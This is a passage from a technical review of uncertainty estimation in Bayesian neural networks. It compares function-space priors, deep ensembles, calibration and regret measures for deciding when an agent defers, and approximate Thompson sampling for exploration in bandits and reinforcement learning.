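*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids the infinite divergence by using the same network for the prior and the approximation. It linearises the network around its mean weights, as in a linearised Laplace approximation, so the outputs of the prior and of the approximation are both Gaussian at any set of inputs. The divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula. During training, the method computes this divergence on several random sets of "context" inputs and uses the largest value as the penalty. To save computation, it computes derivatives only for the last layer's weights and draws the earlier layers' weights at random. Predictions use the original network without linearisation.

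The context inputs tell the network where to be uncertain. Rudner and colleagues choose a prior with high variance at these inputs, so the penalty keeps the network uncertain there and, if its functions are smooth, at similar inputs. They tried single-colour images made from the training data, and real images from a related dataset. These were the results after training on CIFAR-10:

| | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | House numbers ranked as more uncertain (%) |
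|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 93.2 | 0.043 | 94.7 |
| Mean-field, penalty on weights | 90.0 | 0.040 | 92.1 |
| Penalty on functions, single-colour images | 93.4 | 0.034 | 94.8 |
| Penalty on functions, CIFAR-100 images | 93.6 | 0.026 | 98.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.1 | 0.019 | 98.0 |

Both function-space versions use a mean-field Gaussian, so at least some of the poor performance of ordinary mean-field inference must come from its objective and prior. But the function-space network ranked house numbers better than the plain network did only when its context inputs were real photographs. On pictures of clothing, single-colour context images did help. The network ranked handwritten digits as more uncertain than clothing 96.2 percent of the time, compared with 87.0 percent for a plain network and 89.2 percent for an ensemble, and this rose to 99.8 percent with Japanese characters as context.

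D'Angelo and Henning compare this kind of method to training on unfamiliar examples, which seems fair. The agent learns to be uncertain about inputs like the context images, which can help a deferring agent if its designer can guess what sort of unfamiliar input it will meet. The results are less informative about inputs nobody anticipated. The linear approximation is most accurate when the weight variances are small, but the method uses a prior with high variance at the context inputs.

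This approach needs one training run, with an extra pass over the context images at each step, so it should take less training than an ensemble. It stores a mean and variance for every weight. The user can no longer choose an arbitrary prior over functions, because the prior again comes from Gaussian weights in the same network.

### A Gaussian process prior for a Laplace approximation

Cinquin and Pförtner (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, bring that freedom back. They want to replace the usual Gaussian prior on the weights, which they say behaves badly as networks get deeper, with a Gaussian process that can express properties such as smoothness or periodicity. For a Gaussian process with mean zero, the penalty on function values f at a set of inputs is, up to a constant,

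½ fᵀ K⁻¹ f

where K contains the kernel's value for each pair of inputs. Suppose two nearby inputs each have a prior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A function with outputs 1 and 1 then has a penalty of 0.5 nats, while one with outputs 1 and −1 has a penalty of 10. The prior makes the function smooth without referring to any individual weight.

The method linearises the network and applies a Laplace approximation to the resulting log posterior. It never computes a KL divergence between the network and the Gaussian process, so Burt and colleagues' objection doesn't directly apply. It handles large networks with matrix-free algebra, which multiplies by large matrices without storing them. Because the prior is part of the training objective, the method is no longer a quick addition to an already trained network. Cinquin and Pförtner describe it as competitive on general prediction problems,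 so it is mainly useful when a kernel can express what is known about the function.

### Whether a function prior is worth the trouble

A well-tuned prior over weights is much simpler to use than a prior over functions. Giving it heavier tails can improve the network's predictions, though HMC's accuracy on film reviews hardly varied with the prior. Adlam and colleagues add that even without a carefully chosen prior, ordinary ensembles with light weight decay consist of varied functions that are confident near the training data.

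Most of this evidence comes from familiar inputs, where the data can outweigh the prior. It is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs, as D'Angelo and Henning's two weight priors illustrate. In the extreme case, a pixel is always black in training, so the data never change the prior over the weights attached to it.

For images, however, it is hard to say what a better prior would be. If an image shows a vertical line 20 bright pixels tall and one pixel wide, moving the line sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, while deleting it changes only 20. An RBF kernel on pixels therefore treats the blank image as more similar to the original than the shifted image is. D'Angelo and Henning also expect the link between RBF uncertainty and the density of the training data to weaken badly as the dimension grows. *Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference* uses Bayesian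 convolutional networks as its prior for images, so the prior is again defined through weights.

Choosing comparison inputs also gets harder. Random points in a box are reasonable for a table with a few columns, but random images look like static, and random text is a string of unrelated words. The unfamiliar inputs that a language agent needs to notice are mostly fluent sentences, so its designer would have to supply realistic examples of questions it can't answer.

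## Comparisons with ensembles when the data change

Most comparisons of these methods change the inputs to trained networks and measure how much the predictions worsen. Deep ensembles usually perform best, which is the main reason people treat them as the standard for approximations that use less compute. But the result depends on the measure, and some measures provide little information about epistemic uncertainty.

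### Calibration error and its sign

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. To find the calibration error, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) |accₘ − confₘ|

where bin m contains nₘ of the n predictions. If a classifier is 90 percent confident about 100 images and gets 80 right, the error is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if the classifier is 70 percent confident and gets 80 right. But with a fixed confidence threshold, the first classifier would make an agent ask for help too rarely and the second would make it ask too often.

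Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, distinguish the two cases by removing the absolute value. The signed error is then overall accuracy minus average confidence, regardless of the bins. It is −0.1 for the first classifier, which is overconfident, and +0.1 for the second, which is underconfident. The paper reports the ordinary error too, because opposite signed errors can cancel. A classifier that made both sets of predictions would have a signed error of zero but an ordinary error of 0.1.

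An agent can have a low calibration error and still be unable to tell which cases to refer. A classifier that is right 70 percent of the time and always states a confidence of 0.7 has no calibration error, but it gives every case the same score. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) therefore also used the Brier score in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. This score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, and it penalises uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones.

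### The study that set the ranking

Ensembles are highly regarded under distribution shift largely because of experiments by Ovadia and colleagues. They compared a plain network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference, and an ensemble of ten networks. The image classifiers had 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. To shift the data, they distorted the test images in 16 ways at five intensities, as in the later MultiSWAG tests.

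Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion increased. Calibration errors were small and similar at low intensities, but at high intensities the ensemble had the lowest calibration error and the highest accuracy. Temperature scaling was well calibrated on ordinary test images, but its calibration error rose sharply with distortion. Its adjustment is fitted to familiar images and stays the same when accuracy falls.

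The ranking of the methods was different on other kinds of shift. On photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling gave the most uncertain predictions. On handwritten digits, mean-field inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set, but when Ovadia and colleagues rotated the digits or moved them sideways, it had much better Brier scores than any other method and was confidently wrong much less often. An agent that acts alone only when its confidence is high would therefore have made fewer mistakes on the shifted digits with mean-field inference.

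An ensemble of ten also has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might come from size alone. To check this, they doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, which roughly quadruples the weights and computation in most layers. Under medium and strong distortion, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated. They still used less computation than an ensemble of ten, but the result makes size an unlikely explanation. Ensembles kept improving up to 50 members, though five gave most of the benefit.

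### Changes that occur in practice

Blurring a photograph by computer is an artificial kind of shift. Seligmann and colleagues used six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the test data differ from the training data for practical reasons:

| Task | What the network predicts | Main test score | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area, from satellite images | The worse of urban and rural areas | ResNet-18 |
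| iWildCam | Which of 182 animal species a camera recorded | New camera locations, all species counted equally | ResNet-50 |
| FMoW | Which of 62 land uses a satellite image shows | Different years, worst region of the world | DenseNet-121 |
| RxRx1 | Which of 1,139 genetic treatments cells received | New experimental batches | ResNet-50 |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Worst result among comments on different demographic groups | DistilBERT |
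| Amazon | Star rating of a review | New reviewers, at the 10 percent quantile | DistilBERT |

The first four networks are convolutional, and DistilBERT is a transformer, the design behind current language models. Seligmann and colleagues trained each approximation once and also combined several runs into an ensemble.

On the three image classification tasks, ensembles of any method were generally more accurate and less overconfident than a single run of any method. Ensembles of SWAG or dropout networks were only slightly better than ensembles of plain networks. When the single runs were fairly well calibrated, the ensemble tended to be underconfident, as Jordahn and colleagues later found with separately tuned Gaussians.

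A method's performance on its own poorly predicted how well its ensemble would do. On PovertyMap, Bayes by Backprop was among the best calibrated single methods, but its ensemble was the worst calibrated of the ensembles. Last-layer Laplace was the best calibrated single method on the animal photographs, but it was much less accurate than the others on FMoW and RxRx1, where drawing more samples hardly helped.

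Some of the drop in accuracy in such tests has little to do with uncertainty. Seligmann and colleagues tried another WILDS image dataset, Camelyon17, and found that batch normalisation caused a large part of the drop. They considered the dataset less useful for a fair comparison.

### Members that start from the same checkpoint

On the two text tasks, ensembles were no more accurate than single runs, and their calibration was nearly always about the same. The most accurate methods were Bayes by Backprop on the last layer and a related variational method with a low-rank posterior. Seligmann and colleagues looked for simpler explanations for this result. Weaker weight decay made the plain network more accurate, but Bayes by Backprop still beat it on CivilComments. On Amazon, dropout and SWAG were still significantly less accurate when restricted to the last layer.

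However, high accuracy didn't bring good calibration. On the Amazon reviews, Bayes by Backprop was significantly more overconfident than the plain network. SWAG was the least confident method on both text tasks, and it was underconfident on the Amazon reviews. An agent with a fixed confidence threshold would therefore refer too few reviews with Bayes by Backprop and too many with SWAG.

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensembles failed because of fine-tuning. All the members begin as copies of one pre-trained network, with only their last layers starting from different random values, so they start close together in weight space and may end up in the same mode. In the extreme case, fine-tuning leaves the pre-trained features unchanged. Training a classifier's last layer with weight decay then has only one solution, which every member reaches from any starting point. The members would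 therefore make the same prediction for every input, including those for which the agent has no relevant data.

A shared starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the image classifiers also started from a single checkpoint and their ensembles worked well. The text training wasn't much shorter either, with 84,000 updates on CivilComments compared with 97,000 on iWildCam. Perhaps the image networks had to change their features more to suit their new tasks, but nobody tested this. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to that network, as Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge.

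An obvious remedy is to push the members apart during training, as Stein variational gradient descent does. When Seligmann and colleagues tested this method on the image classification tasks, it performed much like a single plain network. They think pushing the members apart probably moved them away from the good pre-trained weights.

### Closeness to HMC under corruption

Seligmann and colleagues also compared the methods' predictions with those from Izmailov and colleagues' HMC samples for CIFAR-10, using clean photographs and three levels of corruption. Predictions from single runs of dropout, SWAG and IVON were all closer to HMC's than a deep ensemble's were. Ensembles of these methods were closer still, and the IVON ensemble was closest at every level. A plain network was furthest away, and last-layer Laplace hardly improved on it.

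This is good evidence that the spread within a mode contributes a lot to the posterior predictive. It seems to conflict with the original HMC study, where an ensemble of 50 came closer to HMC's predictions than mean-field inference did. IVON's use of natural gradients may explain part of the difference.

On corrupted images, HMC itself was no more accurate than one ordinary network, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent should prefer these methods to an ensemble there. Like the original study, the comparison also used only averaged predictions, not the spread between individual predictions.

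### Regret as a test of epistemic uncertainty

Accuracy and calibration can't isolate epistemic uncertainty, because confidence also reflects noise in the labels. The usual alternative is to test whether a method gives unfamiliar inputs higher scores than familiar ones. Paplhám and colleagues show that this out-of-distribution detection task has a different target. The best possible score for it is the ratio

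p_out(x) / p_in(x)

which compares how common an input is in the unfamiliar collection and in the familiar one. The ratio doesn't depend on the labels or on the cost of mistakes. A perfect detector would therefore flag inputs far from the data even if the agent had learned a periodic function and could predict them.

Their alternative is regret, the excess error over the best possible predictor. For logarithmic loss, the regret is Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the true probability of each label for an image and q is the probability the network predicts. If 90 percent of people would label an image a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, the regret is 0.29 nats. If only wrong labels count as errors, the regret is zero, because the network and the best predictor both choose "cat". The average logarithmic regret over the exact posterior equals the mutual information. Mutual information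 is therefore an estimate of regret, and the test measures how well it orders inputs by their actual regret.

The test requires the true probabilities, but most datasets have only one label per input, so Paplhám and colleagues used datasets with repeated human labels. They treated the share of people choosing each label as its true probability. CIFAR-10H, which Aitchison also used, has about 50 labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. DCIC is a set of eight smaller image datasets on subjects such as plankton and tree species. APPA-REAL contains photographs of faces with many guesses of each person's age.

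They compared fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H. Each method's epistemic score determined the order in which an agent accepted images, and they averaged the regret on the accepted images over all acceptance rates. They rescaled the result so that 0 is a perfect order and 1 a random one. The methods' ranking on this measure had a correlation of only 0.18 with their ranking on detecting CIFAR-100 photographs, and 0.04 with their ranking on detecting images from more distant collections, such as house numbers. The regret rankings from two random seeds had a correlation of 0.93, so chance variation doesn't explain the mismatch.

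In the table, places among the fourteen methods are in brackets. The last column is the average regret before rescaling, so it also depends on how good the predictions are:

| | CIFAR-100 ranked as more uncertain (%) | Distant images ranked as more uncertain (%) | Ordering by regret (0 is perfect) | Average regret (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 90.2 (1) | 92.9 (2) | 0.478 (8) | 0.136 (3) |
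| Last-layer Laplace | 87.2 (4) | 90.7 (3) | 0.476 (7) | 0.191 (7) |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 83.7 (7) | 89.3 (5) | 0.557 (12) | 0.228 (11) |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 83.4 (8) | 87.4 (8) | 0.540 (10) | 0.197 (9) |
| Mean-field network | 83.1 (9) | 81.6 (13) | 0.375 (4) | 0.175 (6) |
| SWAG | 82.2 (11) | 83.6 (12) | 0.246 (2) | 0.112 (1) |

The ensemble was one of the best detectors of unfamiliar images but only eighth at ordering familiar ones by regret. SWAG showed nearly the opposite pattern. The ordering score can mislead a designer who uses it alone, because it doesn't measure the size of the regret. An evidential network, which predicts a distribution over class probabilities in one pass, had the best ordering, at 0.153, but the worst average regret, at 0.814 nats. The ensemble ranked third by average regret, much closer to SWAG than it was by ordering.

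SWAG's advantage disappeared on other data. These are the places by regret ordering, out of fifteen methods on DCIC and fourteen on the other two:

| | CIFAR-10H, trained on one label | DCIC, trained on one label | DCIC, trained on all labels | APPA-REAL, trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 7 | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
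| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Mean-field network | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| SWAG | 2 | 14 | 13 | 4 |

With one label per DCIC image, SWAG's average score was 1.017, slightly worse than a random order. Of these methods, only mean-field networks stayed near the top, but they detected unfamiliar images no better than chance when trained on all the DCIC labels. The DCIC rankings are based on averages over eight datasets, and on some of those the ranking changed a lot between seeds.

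The ensemble's poor result on APPA-REAL may have the same cause as the failure on text, since every network there was a small trainable head on the same frozen features. Those features contained enough information for a simple trained classifier to separate the real faces from drawings, dolls and animals 98 percent of the time, while the methods' uncertainty scores did so between 48 and 67.5 percent of the time. Part of that gap comes from differences in image style, because the classifier could also tell real faces in one image source from real faces in the other 94 percent of the time.

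However, regret can't replace tests on unfamiliar data. Paplhám and colleagues measured it on test images from the same source as the training data, and it can't be computed for a photograph that belongs to none of the classes, because there are no true label probabilities to compare with. Their measure also combines errors from a lack of data with errors from imperfect training or an unsuitable network. An agent that will receive new kinds of input still needs to be tested on detecting them, preferably with inputs like the ones its designer expects.

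### Two scores that rise together

Even on familiar inputs, a score meant to measure epistemic uncertainty may mostly follow label noise. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet. Twelve of them give a distribution over predictions, whose uncertainty the paper splits into an aleatoric part, the average entropy of the samples, and an epistemic part, the mutual information. The rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods. An agent that ranked images by mutual information would therefore refer many of the same images as an agent that ranked them by estimated noise.

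The arithmetic of probabilities may account for some of this. Suppose two networks always disagree by 2 in their logits:

| Logits | Probabilities | Average entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.111 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.95 and 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.009 |

The disagreement in logits is the same in both rows, but the mutual information is about twelve times larger where the average prediction is near 0.5. The average entropy is larger there too.

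Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable part at no more than 0.45 and conclude that the decomposition fails. Paplhám and colleagues reply that a high correlation can be accurate. On CIFAR-10H, the true noise and the true regret correlated at 0.87, because networks do worst on images that people also find ambiguous.

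The reply shows that correlation alone is a poor test, but it doesn't show that the decomposition is useful. Paplhám and colleagues also looked at two datasets where total error and regret rank the images differently, so separate estimates could help. Using the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates, instead of its best single estimate, typically reduced the distance from the ideal result by only 4 percent on one dataset and 9 percent on the other, and the results on both remained far from ideal.

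Mucsányi and colleagues suggest taking the two estimates from different methods. The Mahalanobis method scores an input by the distance of its features from those of the training data. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with a plain network's uncertainty, and it was the best detector of mildly corrupted images. But it was the only method trained to detect that level of corruption, and its advantage disappeared at the next level, so a designer who can't predict the shift would gain little from this.

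### Choosing a method and a score for deference

When inputs are familiar, a plain network may be enough for an agent to decide which cases to refer to avoid mistakes. In Mucsányi and colleagues' ImageNet test, most methods scored within 0.014 of the plain network at ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The case for an ensemble is stronger if the inputs are likely to change and it is practical to train several image networks separately. For a fine-tuned language model, a designer should first check whether the ensemble's members disagree more on questions they get wrong.

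The choice of score can matter more than the choice of method. Paplhám and colleagues measured how well different scores ordered images by regret when only wrong labels counted as errors (lower is better). With its epistemic score, last-layer Laplace ordered the images almost at random (0.969), but with its total uncertainty it ordered them well (0.103). The deep ensemble got 0.347 with its epistemic score and 0.066 with its total uncertainty, the best result of any method. For this kind of error, the epistemic score is zero whenever all the sampled networks choose the same label, so many images are tied. Total uncertainty may still be high when the networks all choose the same wrong label.

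If the designer wants to limit both the total error and the regret on the cases the agent keeps, Paplhám and colleagues prove that the ideal score is

(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic

with λ between ½ and 1. At ½ this ranks cases by total uncertainty, and at 1 by epistemic uncertainty alone. The proof uses the true values of both, which an agent has to estimate.

A designer can often choose a method without collecting repeated labels, by using an ordinary labelled test set to rank methods by the errors left after referral. This ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by regret on CIFAR-10H, and a median correlation of 0.81 on the DCIC datasets whose rankings were stable. The approach fails when most of the remaining error is label noise. On one tree dataset, where regret made up only 23 percent of the error, the correlation was 0.25.

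These comparisons didn't give every method the same amount of computation. On CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues' ensemble of five networks took 1,000 passes over the training data, compared with 240 for SWAG before any tuning. But SWAG averaged 30 networks for each prediction, and the ensemble averaged only five. An agent that makes many decisions with one set of trained networks could therefore use less computation overall with the ensemble.

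## Exploration by sampling from an approximate posterior

An agent that explores chooses its own data, so an error in its posterior can do more damage than it would on a fixed dataset. The error changes which actions the agent takes, and therefore the observations used to update the posterior. An agent that wrongly dismisses an action may never try it and so never discover the mistake.

### Bandits, regret and Thompson sampling

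Researchers often study this problem in a contextual bandit. In each round the agent sees some information, called the context, picks one of several actions and receives a reward, but it doesn't find out what rewards the other actions would have given. In a task that Blundell and colleagues used, the context is a description of a mushroom. The reward is 5 for eating an edible mushroom, either 5 or −35 with equal probability for eating a poisonous one, and 0 for leaving a mushroom uneaten. An agent that stops eating after a few bad mushrooms learns nothing more about which ones are edible.

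In a bandit, regret is the expected reward that the agent has lost so far by not always taking the best action. If the agent keeps making mistakes at a constant rate, its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. Under standard assumptions, the regret of exact Thompson sampling after T rounds is at most proportional to √T, so the average loss per round tends to zero.

In each round, a Thompson sampling agent with a Bayesian network draws one set of weights, takes the action for which those weights predict the highest reward in the current context, and updates its posterior with the result. The chance of taking an action is therefore the probability, under the distribution the agent samples from, that this action is best. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) give an example with two actions in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*. Action 1 pays 0.6 on average and action 2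 pays 0.5, both with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. The agent's prior points the wrong way, with means of 0.1 for action 1 and 0.9 for action 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. One approximation multiplies every posterior standard deviation by 0.3 and another multiplies it by 4.5. The bell curves imply these chances of picking action 1 while the agent has not yet tried it:

| Posterior | First round (%) | After learning that action 2 pays 0.5 (%) |
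|---|---|---|
| Too narrow (0.3 times) | 0.008 | 0.4 |
| Exact | 13 | 21 |
| Too wide (4.5 times) | 40 | 43 |

With the narrow posterior, the agent starts with action 2, soon learns that it gives a reward of about 0.5, and then tries action 1 only about once in 260 rounds. Its regret is 0.1 in nearly every round, and its uncertainty about action 1 doesn't shrink because it has no data on that action. With the wide posterior, the agent tries action 1 early but needs about 20 times as much data to become equally sure which action is better. In simulations of 100 rounds, sampling from either approximation led to more regret than sampling from the exact posterior. But both approximations rank the two actions correctly by uncertainty, so an agent that used only this ranking to decide when to defer would do as well as it would with the exact posterior.

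### Whether agents explore too little in practice

Variational inference often makes the variance too small, which could cause this kind of lock-in. Blundell and colleagues acknowledged the risk but reported not seeing it in practice. On the mushroom task, an agent that always took the action with the highest prediction ate nothing for about 1,000 rounds. An agent using Thompson sampling with Bayes by Backprop tried both actions from the start and was soon almost always right. This evidence comes from five runs on one task.

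Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) ran a much broader comparison in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*. They turned eight real datasets, including the mushroom data, into bandit problems and repeated each experiment 50 times. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units, and by default each received 20 or 100 training updates after every 20 rounds.

They also designed a "wheel" task in which exploration is essential. Each context is a random point in a disc. One safe action always pays about 1.2, and the other four usually pay about 1. In an outer ring, however, one of those four pays about 50, and which one it is depends on the quadrant. In the version below, the ring contains about 10 percent of the points. Scores are regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, for versions with default settings:

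| | Mushrooms | Statlog | Covertype | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy network | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 104.7 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 102.4 |
| Dropout | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 108.2 |
| Ensemble of ten | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 102.6 |
| Neural-linear | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| Exact linear model | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 10.7 |

Bayes by Backprop had about half the greedy network's regret on the mushroom task, consistent with Blundell and colleagues' finding, but more than four times its regret on Statlog and twice its regret on Covertype. Tuning on Statlog reduced the method's regret there from 12.6 to 1.9, while tuning on the mushroom task raised its regret there to 10.9. This sensitivity to tuning counts against the method because an agent in a new environment usually can't tune its settings in advance.

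On the wheel, an agent that always took the safe action would score about 120, so the scores above 100 suggest that most methods settled on that action. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the ensemble failed because its members mostly agreed. The real datasets needed less exploration, so the randomness of ordinary training often gave the greedy network enough variety in its choices.

### Why slow convergence hurts

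The poor results of Bayes by Backprop seem to come more from unfinished training than from the mean-field approximation. Riquelme and colleagues applied it to a linear model, for which they could compute both the best mean-field posterior and the exact one. More training per update improved the results but never brought them level with those of the best mean-field posterior. The extra training made a much larger difference than using the exact posterior instead of the best mean-field one.

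An agent in a bandit problem has to act while its posterior is still changing, whereas on a fixed dataset the user can train until the posterior stops changing. Training fully after every reward would take far too much computation. Even without full training, Bayes by Backprop took 1.3 to 46 times as long as the greedy network, depending on the dataset.

The linear experiments also show that a mean-field posterior, though too narrow, can do less harm than a posterior that ignores correlations but keeps each weight's full variance. In the bandits, the mean-field posterior's regret was 3.5 percent of a random agent's on the mushrooms and 34.0 percent on Covertype, close to the exact linear model's. The wider posterior's regret was 86.8 and 73.8 percent. Sampling many weights independently with their full variances often produces combinations that the data have already ruled out, and the agent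 then acts on them.

The neural-linear model avoids unfinished inference because its posterior over the last layer has an exact formula. The agent can update this posterior after every reward and retrain the features less often. Riquelme and colleagues suspect that this separation explains the model's good results. The exact linear model's results support their view, since it did equally well on the wheel without learning any features, though it did much worse on Statlog. Neural-linear took only 1.4 to 2.4 times as long as the greedy network. However, it treats its features as known, and it struggled when the ring contained only 2 percent of the points, scoring 52.6.

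The closeness of an approximate posterior to the exact one can be a misleading test of how well an agent explores. Riquelme and colleagues describe an agent that keeps choosing one poor action. After enough rounds, its approximate posterior matches the exact one for that action, and both stay near the prior for the others. The two distributions may then be close even though the agent has lost a lot of reward.

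### A small error that never goes away

Phan and colleagues prove that a small constant error in the posterior can cause linear regret. They consider a family of divergences that includes both directions of the KL divergence and build a harmful approximation q of the exact posterior p for each direction.

An agent can keep exploring forever even when KL(p ‖ q) is small. Suppose the exact posterior p puts almost all its probability on models in which action 1 is better, and the approximation q moves 5 percent of the probability to models in which action 2 is better. The divergence is only about ln(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats, however concentrated p becomes. But the agent continues to take action 2 in one round out of 20 on average, so if the actions' expected rewards differ by 0.1, its expected regret grows by 0.005 per round.

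For KL(q ‖ p), which variational inference minimises, the approximation explores too little:

1. The prior gives a 90 percent chance that action 2 is better, although action 1 is.
2. The approximation keeps the models that favour action 2 and drops the rest. The divergence is ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats.
3. The agent always takes action 2. The proof assumes that rewards from action 2 reveal nothing about the gap between the actions, so the exact posterior stays at 90 percent.
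4. The same approximation is therefore still only 0.11 nats away in the next round, and the agent loses 0.1 every time.

Forced exploration, in which the agent sometimes picks an action at random, can fix the second failure. The probability of a random choice falls towards zero, but slowly enough for every action to be tried infinitely often. If the probability is 1/t in round t, the agent makes about 14 random choices in the first million rounds. The exact posterior then concentrates on the best action, and if KL(q ‖ p) is bounded, the approximation must do so too. Phan and colleagues prove that regret then grows more slowly than linearly, even if the bound on the error is large. Forced exploration can't fix the first failure, because there the error in the approximation makes the agent keep choosing the worse action.

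These are worst cases, and Phan and colleagues stress that low regret remains possible with an approximate posterior. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) shows that regret can grow more slowly than linearly if the sum of the two divergences stays bounded. Both constructions violate this condition, because KL(q ‖ p) grows without limit in the first as the exact posterior becomes certain, and KL(p ‖ q) is infinite in the second. In practice, an agent can't measure either divergence for a large network because it doesn't have the exact posterior.

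### Exploring over many steps

In reinforcement learning, actions also change the situation the agent faces next, so reaching a reward may take a long series of correct choices. Deep Sea is a standard test of this. In a version that Osband and colleagues used, the agent starts at the top left of an N by N grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is at the far right, which the agent reaches by moving right every time. The action that moves the agent right varies randomly between squares, so repeating one action doesn't work. Random exploration needs on the order of 2^N attempts, or about a million for N = 20.

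A Thompson sampling agent draws one model at the start of an attempt and follows it to the end. If the model predicts a reward at the far right, the agent takes every step needed to check, despite the penalty for each one. If it drew a new model at each step, it would often turn back halfway.

Many agents learn such tasks with Q-learning, in which a network predicts the total future reward of each action. The training target is the reward just received plus the network's own prediction for the next state. Osband and colleagues show that a common way of adding variational inference to this method loses the uncertainty. Suppose state A always leads to state B without a reward, and the agent's estimate of B's value has a variance of 1. A's value should be equally uncertain. If the agent treats the two values as independent and fits A by squared error, the expected error is

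(difference in means)² + variance of A + variance of B

which is smallest when A has no variance. The agent is then certain about A and has no reason to pass through it to learn about B. An ensemble avoids this if each member uses its own predictions as targets, since a member that is optimistic about B then becomes optimistic about A too.

### Randomised prior functions

An ordinary ensemble has another weakness in such tasks. Until the agent finds a reward, every member can fit the data by predicting zero everywhere, so no member gives the agent a reason to explore. Osband and colleagues solve this by adding a fixed random network to each member. Member k predicts

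f_k(x) + p_k(x)

where p_k is a randomly initialised network that training never changes. Training adjusts f_k so that the sum fits the data, with each member seeing its own noisy or resampled version. The members come to agree where there are data, while p_k helps to keep them different elsewhere. When the agent reaches a new state, some member is likely to predict a high value for an untried action there.

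For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the method draws exact posterior samples if the noise added to the targets and the penalty on f_k match the model. In the two-weight example, training on inputs of the form (1, −1) leaves the sum of the weights at its random prior value. The variance between members is then 3.8 at (1, 1) and 0.2 at (1, −1), which matches the exact posterior. If the members had weight decay but no prior functions, they would all predict zero at (1, 1).

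Osband and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 networks on grids with N from 5 to 60. Only ensembles with prior functions solved the large grids, and their learning time grew roughly as N³. Ensembles without priors did better than random exploration but failed as the grid grew, as did ensembles in which weight decay pulled each member towards its own random starting weights. Dropout also did badly.

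They then used a task in which the agent must swing up a pole that starts hanging from a cart. The agent earned a reward only while the pole was upright, balanced and centred, and was penalized for moving the cart. Only the ensemble with prior functions achieved a positive total reward. The prior functions also made a large difference in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, though that result is an average of only three runs. Osband and colleagues chose all these tasks because they require exploration, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks where rewards are easy to find.

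### Epistemic neural networks and joint predictions

An epistemic neural network takes an extra random input z, called the epistemic index, along with the ordinary input x. Each value of z selects one version of the network's function, much as drawing weights does in a Bayesian neural network, but training need not follow Bayes' rule. A deep ensemble is a special case in which z specifies which member to use.

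The epinet, tested in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, adds a small network to an ordinary one. The small network receives a random input z and some of the ordinary network's features, and outputs the sum of a trainable part and a fixed random prior function. To explore, the agent draws z at the start of each attempt and keeps it until the end.

Keeping z fixed also lets the agent make joint predictions. For a set of inputs, it calculates the probability of a whole combination of labels under each z, then averages over z.

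The DeepMind team used the Neural Testbed, a benchmark whose data come from small random networks, to compare methods' predictions with their decisions. Methods that made better joint predictions on the testbed also tended to make better decisions in bandits and small reinforcement learning tasks. Accuracy on single inputs could not explain the differences, because most methods were equally good at it. The epinet matched or beat large ensembles with orders of magnitude less computation. These results are good evidence that joint accuracy matters for exploration, but the experiments were small, costing less than 10 dollars to run on rented computers, and don't establish that the same ranking of methods holds for large networks.

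### Colder posteriors in Q-learning

*Priors Matter* found that sharpening the posterior helped a Q-learning agent that explores by sampling from it, although sharpening should be risky for such an agent. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan ran ten sampling chains in parallel and used one sampled network at a time to choose actions. They tested temperatures of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on four simplified Atari games from the MinAtar collection, with 50 runs each. Lower temperatures, which sharpen the posterior, clearly gave higher scores, even in the game they had used to tune the agent at T = 1. On Deep Sea, an ensemble of MAP networks also did better than the posterior at T = 1.

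At T = 0, each chain only searches for a MAP estimate, but the ten networks can still disagree because they start from different weights. The result suggests that disagreement between separately trained networks was more useful here than the additional spread from sampling, but it doesn't show that an agent can explore without uncertainty.

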